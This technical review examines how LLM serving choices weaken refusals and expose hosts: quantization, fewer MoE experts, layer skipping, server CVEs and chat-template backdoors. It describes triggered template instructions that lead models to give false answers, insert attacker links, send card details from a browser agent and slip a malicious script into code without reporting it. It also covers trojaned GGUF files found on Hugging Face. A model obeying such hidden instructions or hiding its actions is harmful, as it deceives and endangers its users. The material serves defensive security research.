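In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on the paper's direct refusal measure, while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. An operator who checked only quality would have approved these versions. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a second judge, confirmed all seven cases.

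Quantization may not have caused the whole drop. Kadadekar combined earlier GGUF results with newer AWQ and GPTQ results, so the software may have changed along with the format. The two worst cases were both versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which had also lost many refusals when it moved from Ollama to vLLM and TGI without 4-bit compression. Their quality scores rose by more than 8 points, which is odd for a method that discards information and suggests that something else had changed.

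*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports much smaller effects for AWQ and GPTQ, which changed the share of safe answers to English jailbreak prompts by between −4.6 and +0.7 percentage points. The largest drop was for Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ, from 83.3 to 78.7 percent. The standard deviations for that model were above 3 points, so even this drop could be partly noise.

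Results for medical requests were similar. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful medical requests from 37.3 to 30.7 percent, although of the five models tested it best kept its accuracy on medical questions. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of precision, since the five models' refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent.

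Very low precision is riskier, but its effect is still unpredictable. In Banterhearts' tests with 2-bit GGUF files, Llama 3.2 1B's safety score fell by 35 points, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose by 6. These results support testing refusals separately for each quantized file, with the server and template held fixed, rather than relying on a general rule such as "4 bits are safe".

### Options that save memory or skip work

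Some servers can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. This leaves the model file unchanged, so comparing files would not reveal it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals on 320 requests from HarmBench. The table shows the refusal rates in percent for three of the models it tested.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
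|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |

All three models refused far less with a 2-bit cache, but the effect of a 3-bit cache varied by model. A model can also change which requests it refuses while its overall refusal rate stays about the same. With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, but the model complied with 13.3 percent of the requests it had previously refused. New refusals of other requests offset most of the lost ones.

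Speculative decoding saves time instead of memory. A small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The exact version produces outputs with the same probabilities as the main model alone. A "lossy" version accepts more of the drafted tokens to gain speed. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this relaxed checking can substantially weaken resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection. It also found that vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM support lossy decoding.

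Many recent open models contain groups of small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In vLLM and llama.cpp, an operator can lower the number of experts per token with one line of configuration. Potraghloo and colleagues tested the effect in vLLM on nine models, keeping about two thirds of the usual experts. They compared each model with its unmodified version on the same 472 harmful requests. When the prompt also told the model not to refuse, the share of harmful answers rose significantly in three models:

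- Qwen1.5-MoE: by 18.4 points, from 46.6 to 65.0 percent
- OLMoE: by 9.5 points
- DeepSeek-V2-Lite: by 6.6 points

Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most 1.8 points in these models. Two human graders who didn't know which version had produced an answer put the increase for Qwen1.5-MoE at 13.6 points, smaller than the automatic estimate but still large. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B, became safer. OLMoE's increase grew to 36.0 points with only half the experts.

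Most of the damage occurred while the model processed the prompt and chose its first few tokens. This fits earlier findings that safety training mainly changes the start of an answer. Potraghloo and colleagues built SafeStart, a change to vLLM that uses all experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, and fewer after that. On 889 new requests, using fewer experts raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 percentage points without SafeStart and by 0.6 to 2.6 points with it. For two of the three models, a statistical test showed that SafeStart was not worse than the original by more than a fixed margin.

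SafeStart kept at least 85 percent of the generation speedup from using fewer experts at batch sizes of 8 and 32. Using fewer experts made generation 15 to 28 percent faster with eight requests in a batch, but with 128 requests, four of the six timed models sped up by at most 5 percent. On a busy server, where batches are large, this change could therefore make a model refuse less often while barely speeding it up.

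Adaptive depth also reduces computation, by letting a token skip some of the model's layers. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two existing methods on harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection. The full Llama model gave harmful answers to 8.33 percent of them, compared with 41.67 percent with FlexiDepth and 31.25 percent with DiffSkip. Restoring skipped layers helped more consistently while the model processed the prompt than while it wrote the answer, which agrees with the SafeStart result.

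Li and Harris then trained their own method, also called SafeDepth, to consider safety when choosing layers. It did 24.5 percent less computation than FlexiDepth on these requests and lowered the rate of harmful answers to 30.21 percent, which is slightly better than DiffSkip but more than three times the full model's rate. Part of the difference from the full model may come from that model's general caution, since it also refused 21.88 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while SafeDepth refused only 8.59 percent. These adaptive methods need additional trained components, so an operator is unlikely to turn one on by accident, whereas a single configuration line can reduce the number of experts.

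## What can a different server or file loader expose on the host machine?

Changing servers can also affect whether a stranger can run programs on the operator's computer. An inference server reads files from people the operator may not know, accepts requests from users and processes whatever text the model writes. A mistake in the code that handles any of these can give an attacker the same access to the machine that the server has. Security researchers list such mistakes under CVE numbers and score their severity from 0 to 10. In many of the cases below, two operators with the same model faced different risks because they used different software versions or start-up options.

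### Running the chat template

The package llama-cpp-python lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), the package took the chat template from a GGUF file and ran it in Jinja2 without a sandbox. A Jinja2 template can read the attributes of the Python objects it receives and call their methods. From almost any object, it can reach the rest of the Python interpreter, including functions that start other programs. The author of a GGUF file could therefore run code on the machine of anyone who used the package to chat with the model. Kodem's *CVE-2024-34359* lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected and 0.2.72 as fixed.

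Jinja2's sandbox blocks access to the attributes that lead to the Python interpreter. Jinja2 still runs in Python, though, so the sandbox must block every route to the interpreter. Minja and llama.cpp's own template engine are written in C++ and don't use Python. They give templates a fixed set of operations on text, numbers and lists, so the 2024 flaw has no equivalent in them. They can still contain memory errors.

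Even a template that can't reach the interpreter can waste the server's resources, for example with a very long loop. vLLM let users send their own template with a request, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* describes how this could exhaust the processor or memory and stop the service. Checking the model's files would not have prevented this, because the harmful template came from the user.

### Loading the weights

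A file in safetensors, the usual format for full-precision releases, begins with a header that lists the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) and the positions where each tensor's data starts and ends. The loader accepts the file only if the first tensor starts at the beginning of the data, each later one starts where the previous one ends, and the last one ends where the data ends, so there can be no gaps or leftover bytes.

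GGUF runtimes only require the last tensor to end within the file (*b*ₙ ≤ *L*) and ignore any bytes after it, so a GGUF file can carry unrelated material while the model loads and answers normally. Researchers have found malware in GGUF files, but bytes that the runtime ignores do nothing until another program reads them. An operator who moves from vLLM with safetensors to llama.cpp with GGUF loses the stricter safetensors check. Comparing the file's checksum with one from a trusted publisher would reveal whether someone added bytes later.

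Neither format protects against code that comes alongside the weights. Some model repositories include Python files, and operators can set vLLM not to run them. But from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, two of vLLM's model files ignored that setting when they loaded parts of a model, according to *CVE-2026-27893* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A malicious repository could therefore run code on a server even if its operator had explicitly forbidden it.

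Another of vLLM's checks depended on how the operator started Python. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM used an "assert" statement to guard the loading of activation functions, which are small mathematical functions inside the network. Python skips assert statements in its optimised mode, so starting it in that mode removed the check without warning. A malicious model could then run code on the server, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523*.

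### Turning model output into tool calls

vLLM added a tool-call parser for Qwen3-Coder in July 2025. The parser has to convert each argument in the model's output from text into a value, such as a number or a list. If the application had not declared the argument's type, or the parser did not recognise it, the parser passed the text to eval(), a Python function that runs text as code. Any user who could get the model to write code as an argument could therefore run that code on the server, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026).

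According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, this flaw, CVE-2025-9141, could be exploited only if the operator had enabled tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the request contained an argument without a recognised type. Version 0.10.0 of vLLM introduced the flaw and version 0.10.1.1 patched it. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates both the disclosure and the patch to 20 August 2025.

An operator running version 0.10.0 with a different parser was not exposed to this flaw, even with the same weights. Operators usually choose a parser to match the model, so switching to Qwen3-Coder could have introduced the risk even if the server stayed the same. GitLab (2025) describes a different weakness in vLLM's parser for calls in Python notation. The parser searched the output with a pattern so complicated that an attacker could slow the server down or make it unavailable.

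Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the Qwen3-Coder flaw as important rather than critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That may understate the risk for agents, because a model that reads web pages or emails can receive instructions from people without an account. A prompt injection in that text might have caused the model to write the harmful argument.

### Handling requests

According to vLLM's *Security*, an API key protects only addresses that begin with /v1. The /invocations address gives access to the same inference functions without a key. Anyone who can reach the server can also pause generation for all users. In development mode, which *Security* warns against using in production, one address lets callers execute arbitrary methods on the engine. *Security* recommends placing the server behind a proxy that forwards only requests to approved addresses.

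The risk also depends on the kinds of content a model accepts. Before version 0.14.1, vLLM's error messages about faulty images could reveal information about the server's memory. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how an attacker could combine this leak with a flaw in an image decoder to run code. Servers that processed images or videos from outside sources faced the highest risk.

Some flaws affect only one family of models. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that in versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x, attackers without a login could exhaust a server's memory through Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read images. Replacing a text model with Nemotron-VL on one of those versions would have given attackers a new way to crash the server.

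### Add-ons and connections between machines

LMCache is an add-on that speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing intermediate results for reuse. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that other processes connect to over a network port. On 7 October 2026, the software company JFrog disclosed that anyone who could reach this port could run code on the cache server. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this was possible because the port required no login and LMCache decoded one type of message with pickle, a Python format that can carry code and run it during decoding. LMCache did this before checking what kind of message it had received.

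The severity score was 9.8, but exposure varied with the installation:

- LMCache inside a single vLLM process did not open the port at all.
- A separate cache server accepted connections only from its own machine by default.
- LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, made the server listen on every network interface.

In the project's official container images, the process also ran as root, the account with full privileges. An operator who followed the official example could therefore be much more exposed than one who kept the default.

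The flaw affected versions 0.3.9 through 0.5.5 and had no patch when it was disclosed. LMCache has since fixed it in version 0.5.6 by replacing pickle with a safer message format, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a record dated 16 October.

LMCache may still have other flaws. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four in versions through 0.5.5 and shows no patch for any of them. One involves a management server that listened on every network interface by default and let callers read credentials and delete cached data without logging in. The Hacker News reports that test releases of 0.5.6 restricted an administration server to the local machine, so upgrading may at least reduce this exposure.

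Pickle has caused the same problem in several servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Oligo Security traced flaws in vLLM, SGLang and software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft to the unsafe use of pickle with ZeroMQ, a messaging library that LMCache also uses. Developers had copied the faulty code from one project to another, so an operator who changes servers to escape such a flaw may find it in the new server too.

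Later cases mostly involve optional features. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in SGLang's module for generating images and other media. LMDeploy's flaw was in disaggregated serving, which divides the work on a request between machines. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* notes that LMDeploy checked a message's type only after decoding it, the same mistake as in LMCache. Installations without disaggregated serving were safe, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-76850*.

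llama.cpp is written in C++ and doesn't use pickle for this purpose, but its optional RPC server, which spreads a model over several machines, had a memory error. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that a copy operation with an empty block of data skipped a size check and could write to the wrong part of memory.

| Software | Optional part | Cause | Affected versions | Fixed in |
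|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCache | multiprocess cache server | pickle | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 0.5.6 |
| SGLang | media generation module | pickle | before 0.5.10 | 0.5.10 |
| LMDeploy | disaggregated serving | pickle | 0.9.2 to before 0.16.0 | 0.16.0 |
| llama.cpp | RPC server | memory error | b11450 to b12657 | b12658 |

In July 2026, SGLang had another pickle flaw, in its backup system for mixture-of-experts models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) reports a risk only where the feature is enabled and attackers can reach it over the network.

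### Prompt caches shared between users

Some differences between servers put users' data at risk rather than the host machine. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system message. A prefix cache stores the intermediate results for that text so the server doesn't have to recalculate them. According to *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), vLLM and SGLang both have such a cache on by default.

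A cached beginning makes the answer start sooner, so a user can measure the delay to learn whether somebody else has recently sent the same text. To prevent this, vLLM offers an optional value called a cache salt. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks and identifies each one by a hash, a short number calculated from its contents:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)

Here *t*ᵢ stands for the block's tokens, *e*ᵢ for any extra information and *h*ᵢ₋₁ for the previous block's hash. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the salt goes into the first block. Each hash depends on the one before, so the salt changes all the later hashes too, and only requests with the same salt can share cached results. If every user has a different salt, the server has to process a common system message separately for each of them.

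Hosted services differ in how they separate customers' caches by default. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI hosting, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic separate caches by organisation or workspace. At Weights & Biases, requests with the same beginning may share a cache unless the customer sets a salt. Two organisations that move from separate OpenAI accounts to a shared vLLM server could therefore lose this separation if nobody adds salts to the requests.

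Before vLLM 0.30.0, released on 22 September 2026, a malformed salt could crash servers that used LMCache's multiprocess connector, according to The Hacker News. The flaw did not let an attacker run code.

A cache can also return the wrong results if two different prompts have the same hash. Wu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on two processor cores to find such a collision in vLLM, which used Python's built-in hash function at the time. They could make the server use cached results from a malicious system message when it answered other users. SGLang was not vulnerable to these collisions. vLLM switched its default to SHA-256, a much stronger hash function, in version 0.11. A faster option is still available, with a warning that it increases the risk of leaking private information between customers.

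An add-on can reintroduce a weak hash. LMCache reduced image identifiers to 16 bits, which leaves only 65,536 possible values. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 1.1, partly because an attacker needs local access. But an operator who checked only vLLM's hash setting would have missed it.

### What an upgrade does not change

A patch removed the eval() call from vLLM's parser and pickle from LMCache's messages. Operators can find such defects by comparing their installed versions with the public records. Sometimes developers recommend replacing the affected part instead of patching it. vLLM's old V0 engine has a flaw that can let attackers run code when the model is spread over several machines. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the developers decided not to fix it because the repair would be extensive and the engine has been off by default since version 0.8.0.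 The newer V1 engine does not have the flaw.

Other differences are part of the design. vLLM uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library, for communication between processes. PyTorch sends these messages unencrypted, accepts connections without checking who is connecting, and omits access control for speed. Its developers intend this feature for private networks only. In some configurations, even a single-machine vLLM installation opens a PyTorch port on every network interface, so the operator needs a firewall even with the latest version.

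GGUF's tolerance of extra bytes and vLLM's optional cache salts are design choices, so a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions will not report them. An upgrade may not correct an unsafe setting that the operator has already copied. LMCache 0.5.6 removed the pickle flaw, but a cache server set up from the old Kubernetes example will keep listening on every network interface until the operator changes its configuration.

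## How do attackers use the parts shipped around the weights?

A fully patched server will still run a chat template that someone has tampered with. The template adds text to the prompt, as every template does, so it doesn't need a software flaw.

### From developer to operator

Several parties often handle the template and tokenizer data before they reach the operator's machine. Someone can alter them at any stage without changing the weights.

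| Stage | What happens to the files | How someone could tamper with them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | publishes the template and tokenizer data as small text files next to the weights | an impostor copies the repository under a similar name and edits these files |
| Converter | packs them into a GGUF file with quantized weights | the converter, or anyone who republishes the file, puts in a different template |
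| Hub | stores the file and displays a template on the model's page | the uploader replaces the file after people have started to trust it |
| Operator | downloads the file and runs its template on every request | a third party offers a harmful replacement template |

Attackers can reach many people just by imitating a developer. In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter copied the original's description almost word for word and included a loader file that installed information-stealing software on Windows. The repository had over 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

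ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed the loading software to the attacker's Python code. The code ran if the operator had allowed code from the repository. A second model from the same account had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories on the day they appeared.

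GGUF makes the template harder to inspect because it stores the text in a binary file that is often several gigabytes. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned in 2025 that a model's repository page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

### Why people install templates from strangers

Many people replace a model's template because the official one fails on their server. scchow's *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.3)* offers a single file that replaces the official templates of three Qwen generations. According to its documentation, Qwen 3.8's own template stops with an error if the application turns reasoning off. It also crashes when a tool call's arguments arrive as text, which is how standard clients send them. Other official Qwen templates use filters that work in Python but crash C++ engines. One fix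 deals with a silent error in minja that could delete an entire message if the text the template was replacing came at the beginning.

An operator can install the new template with a start-up option in llama.cpp, or by pasting it into a settings field in LM Studio, a desktop application for running models. The repository credits the fixes to another developer, Frédéric Guigand, and the test suite to a third, Juan Calderon-Perez. An operator who installs the template therefore relies on several people besides Alibaba and the server's developers.

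Nothing suggests that any of them acted in bad faith. The repository comes with 101 automated tests, but the ones it lists cover things like formatting, tool calls and caching, not refusals. The template also does more than fix errors. For example, it lets users turn reasoning on or off by writing a tag in a message. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3's reasoning switch affected how often the model gave unsafe answers, so someone who installs this file to stop a crash may also change the model's refusals.

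### A template that waits for a phrase

Fogel and colleagues studied what a malicious supplier could do with the same opportunity. Their altered templates follow a simple rule:

*T*′(*m*) = *π* + *T*(*m*) if the latest user message contains *τ*; otherwise *T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*)

Here *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation, *τ* the trigger phrase and *π* the attacker's instruction. When the trigger appears, the altered template *T*′ puts the attacker's instruction before the operator's system message, where models are trained to give instructions the most weight. Without the trigger, both templates produce the same prompt. An attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway.

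The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In this experiment, the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger. Using the trigger with the original template tests whether the phrase alone changes the answers, and using the altered template without the trigger tests whether the backdoor stays inactive. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

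| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.8 | 4.4 |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6 | 14.8 |

In the other two conditions, every model's accuracy stayed within 6 percentage points of the baseline, and most differences were far smaller. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. One question was what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him. With the original template, the answer was the priesthood, which is correct, but with the triggered template it was a career as a medical doctor.

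Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way. The Llama results fit this idea because the larger models obeyed the hidden instruction more often. The study didn't establish a causal link, though, and Qwen3 4B still answered two thirds of the questions correctly.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include an attacker's link in its answer. When the trigger was present, models included a visible link in about 90 percent of answers, a link hidden in the answer's formatting in 81 percent, and an encoded link in 67 percent. They never included a link in the other three conditions.

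### The same file on four servers

Moving a tampered file to a different server did not remove the backdoor. Fogel and colleagues repeated both experiments with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. All figures in the table are percentages, and the link figures combine visible, hidden and encoded links.

| Model | Measure | llama.cpp | Ollama | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
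| Llama 3.1 8B | correct, altered template, no trigger | 95.8 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| | correct, altered template, trigger | 7.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| | link included, trigger | 58.0 | 54.5 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | correct, altered template, no trigger | 92.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| | correct, altered template, trigger | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| | link included, trigger | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
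| Mistral 7B | correct, altered template, no trigger | 86.0 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 |
| | correct, altered template, trigger | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| | link included, trigger | 83.2 | 88.0 | 79.0 | 84.0 |

Fogel and colleagues conclude that using different servers provides no protection "by construction", because each server runs the template before the prompt reaches the model. That holds only when the server uses the template inside the file. Ollama may receive a separate, shorter template and ignore the embedded one, as in the Gemma 4 case. The backdoor would then disappear along with the template's legitimate features, but it could return if the operator later moved the file to llama.cpp.

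### When the model can act

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues ran a tampered Qwen3 14B in browser-use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. They chose a trigger that appears naturally during an online purchase. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the order normally. It sent nothing in three trials that did not reach the checkout.

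In another demonstration, a tampered coding model in the software-development platform OpenHands added a malicious script to the web application it was building and did not mention the script in its summary for the developer. Each demonstration used only a few trials, so the results show that these attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on two benchmarks, all with the altered template. The attacker wanted the agent to carry out a harmful task on AgentDojo and to use a particular tool on Agent Security Bench.

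| Model | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.9 | 15.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 | 7.0 | 15.8 |

On AgentDojo, no model exceeded 0.8 percent without the trigger. Results on the second benchmark are weaker for GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which sometimes chose the attacker's tool even without a hidden instruction. Qwen3's low rate on AgentDojo may not reflect resistance to the attack. In about 46 percent of its failures, its reasoning covered only the user's task, and in another 28 percent it ran out of tokens before acting.

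Defences against prompt injection hardly helped, because they protect against instructions in tool results or user messages, while the altered template writes to the system message. The only large effect was on Agent Security Bench, where a warning to the model cut the attack's success rate on Mistral from 83.0 to 36.2 percent, but with the warning, Mistral also failed every ordinary task.

### Templates that protect the model

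The template's position in front of the model can also serve the operator. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that removes role markers from the user's text and labels the text as untrusted. They tested it with 100 jailbreak prompts on one model from each of the seven families. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was:

- 61 percent with neither protection
- 67 percent with a safety-oriented system message
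- 69 percent with the protective template
- 73 percent with both

The models refused almost none of the harmless questions in any setting. The results for individual models are rough because each model got only 100 prompts. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding the template to the system message lowered refusals from 73 to 63 percent, so an operator would need to test the combination on the model they use.

A protective template can't stop a template backdoor, because an attacker who replaces the template also removes the protection. An operator could also lose the protection accidentally by moving to a server that uses its own copy of the template.

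### What scans of public files have found

Until late 2026, there was little evidence that attackers used template backdoors outside research. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes a survey by the software company Splunk of the roughly 157,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The survey reduced their metadata to about 50 distinct templates worth reading. Some people had customised their templates, but Hodgkinson found no malicious ones. When the template on a model's page differed from the one in the file, the reason was usually innocent, such as support for another server.

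The survey downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to read the template but would miss a program hidden after the weights. Another scanning project, *Canary*, reports 24 dangerous templates among 185,000 models. Twenty contained code that could run on a host with a vulnerable loader, and four manipulated the model's answers. At least one of those four came from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been a demonstration rather than an attack.

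Clearer evidence of real attacks came from the security project Malspark. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, and the models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

An account called Mir2k had published two of them. Both files contained a Windows trojan after the weights, where model runtimes don't read. The template told the model to begin every answer with a command. Running that command would start the trojan, but just loading the model would not. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam.

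Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. People who downloaded the models before that date received the trojan but not the instruction that would lead them to start it. The two models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

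The other three models, from the account timdedid, were identical copies aimed at agents. When a common English phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The evidence doesn't fully support the word "victims" in Düzgün's title, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many users ran the command or how many agents ran the script. The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), so Düzgün found about one malicious repository in 45,000. The true number may be higher, because a scan finds only the kinds of tampering it can detect. These scans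 also provide little evidence about tampered tokenizer data, since they concentrated on templates and hidden programs.

On 29 November, Cornelißen independently checked part of Düzgün's report. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then, but Ollama's public library still offered a timdedid model with 173 downloads. Its model file had the same hash as the malicious file in the report, which confirms that the file was still in circulation. Cornelißen did not run the model, so the check does not show whether its template worked in Ollama.

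Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for violating its content policy. But when Fogel and colleagues reported template backdoors earlier, in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that the backdoors were not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

### What each check can catch

No single check covers both the template and everything else in the file.

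| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | any change since someone recorded the hash | tampering before that point |
| Pinned version | a later replacement by the uploader | harmful content already in the pinned version |
| Comparison with the developer's template | even a one-line addition | tampering elsewhere in the file |
| Digital signature | a file or template that the signer did not approve | a dishonest or careless signer |
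| Template scanner | familiar patterns of hidden instructions | disguised instructions |
| Hub's malware scan | known malware and unsafe code | harmful instructions in ordinary text |

Pinning versions would have only partly protected operators from the Mir2k files. An operator who had pinned the versions from 24 November would have avoided the harmful templates that arrived two days later, but would still have had the trojan on disk. Hashes are also of limited use for quantized GGUF files. Quantization changes the data, so a developer's hash of the full-precision weights can't verify the quantized file. The operator can check it only against a hash from the converter, who might be the attacker.

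The template is easier to verify because it should survive conversion unchanged. Fogel and colleagues published a program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every difference. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) recommends comparing the exact bytes with a trusted copy, since a reviewer could miss characters that are invisible on screen. But the comparison also flags harmless changes, such as the Qwen repairs, vLLM's adapted templates and the developer's own updates, so someone still has to read the differences and decide whether they are safe.

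Signatures could show who approved a template. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) calls for model developers to sign their templates, but GGUF files currently circulate without signatures or a record of who converted them. Even if Alibaba signed its Qwen templates, the signature wouldn't cover a repaired one, so an operator who needed the repair would have to decide whether to trust the person who made it. Mir2k could also have signed its own files, but the signature would have proved only that they came from Mir2k.

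Template scanners look for suspicious combinations of operations. Fogel and colleagues give the example of a template that searches a user's message for a particular text and then adds an instruction to the system message. They expect a scanner that checks for such patterns to catch their own backdoors, but warn that an attacker could disguise the logic. A simple scanner might also flag the repaired Qwen template, which searches messages for reasoning tags and changes the system message accordingly, even though this feature is documented and harmless in intent.

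Hugging Face's scans mostly look for other threats. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, Protect AI's tool catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. Since October 2025, the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), which collects findings from many virus scanners. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several tampered models to the hub, and its scans raised no warning. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also missed the live files in Düzgün's tests, although two of those files contained an actual trojan.

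File size may be part of the reason. Cornelißen, citing Hugging Face's documentation, writes that its virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which would exclude many GGUF files. But Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the scanner checks every file and mentions no limit. Either way, a missing warning is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, checks the template and the bytes after the weights. It can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data. Cornelißen had not tested the scanner and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation, because it is new software from a source the operator may not know.

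An operator can also start the server with a reviewed template instead of the one in the file, as ThreatRoundup recommends. A backdoor in the embedded template then never runs, even if no scanner would recognise it. But the operator has to keep the reviewed copy up to date, and a trojan stored after the weights in the file stays on the disk. Restricting what an agent may do helps even when a bad template gets through, because the timdedid instruction does no harm if the agent can't run commands.

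## Can a test show that two components behave alike?

A swap can change a model's behaviour even if the operator has verified every file, because the programs that process the files differ. Conformance tests compare what these programs produce. The strictest require two programs to produce identical prompt text or token ids. Others compare the model's answers statistically, because answers vary even between identical runs.

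### Comparing text and token ids

minja's tests, described earlier, require exactly the text that Python's Jinja2 produces. They need no model or graphics card, and a single missing line break makes them fail. To pass them, minja even has its own code for printing structured values the way Python does.

llama.cpp's *test-chat-template.cpp* instead stores the expected text for each template. It formats a short, harmless conversation and compares the result. Some templates have two expected results, one for llama.cpp's older built-in formatter and one for its Jinja engine. For Gemma 7B, the older formatter leaves an empty line between the system message and the user's first message, while the Jinja engine writes only a line break. For OpenChat 3.5, only the Jinja engine labels the system message. Both programs pass although they build different prompts, so the tests catch accidental changes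 in either one but don't show that an operator can exchange them.

The test program also has a mode that prints which parts of the prompt came from the template and which came from the messages. An operator could use this mode to check llama.cpp's input marking, but in the version that Debian packages, the command-line option for selecting it has no effect.

Chat Bricks, a library that prepares conversations for training, also compares token ids. Its tests run on every code change and cover conversations with and without system messages and tools, according to the library's *Verification & correctness*. Comparing ids exposes errors that are not visible in the text, such as a doubled start token. The documentation recommends separately checking a four-turn conversation that includes a tool call before training an unfamiliar model.

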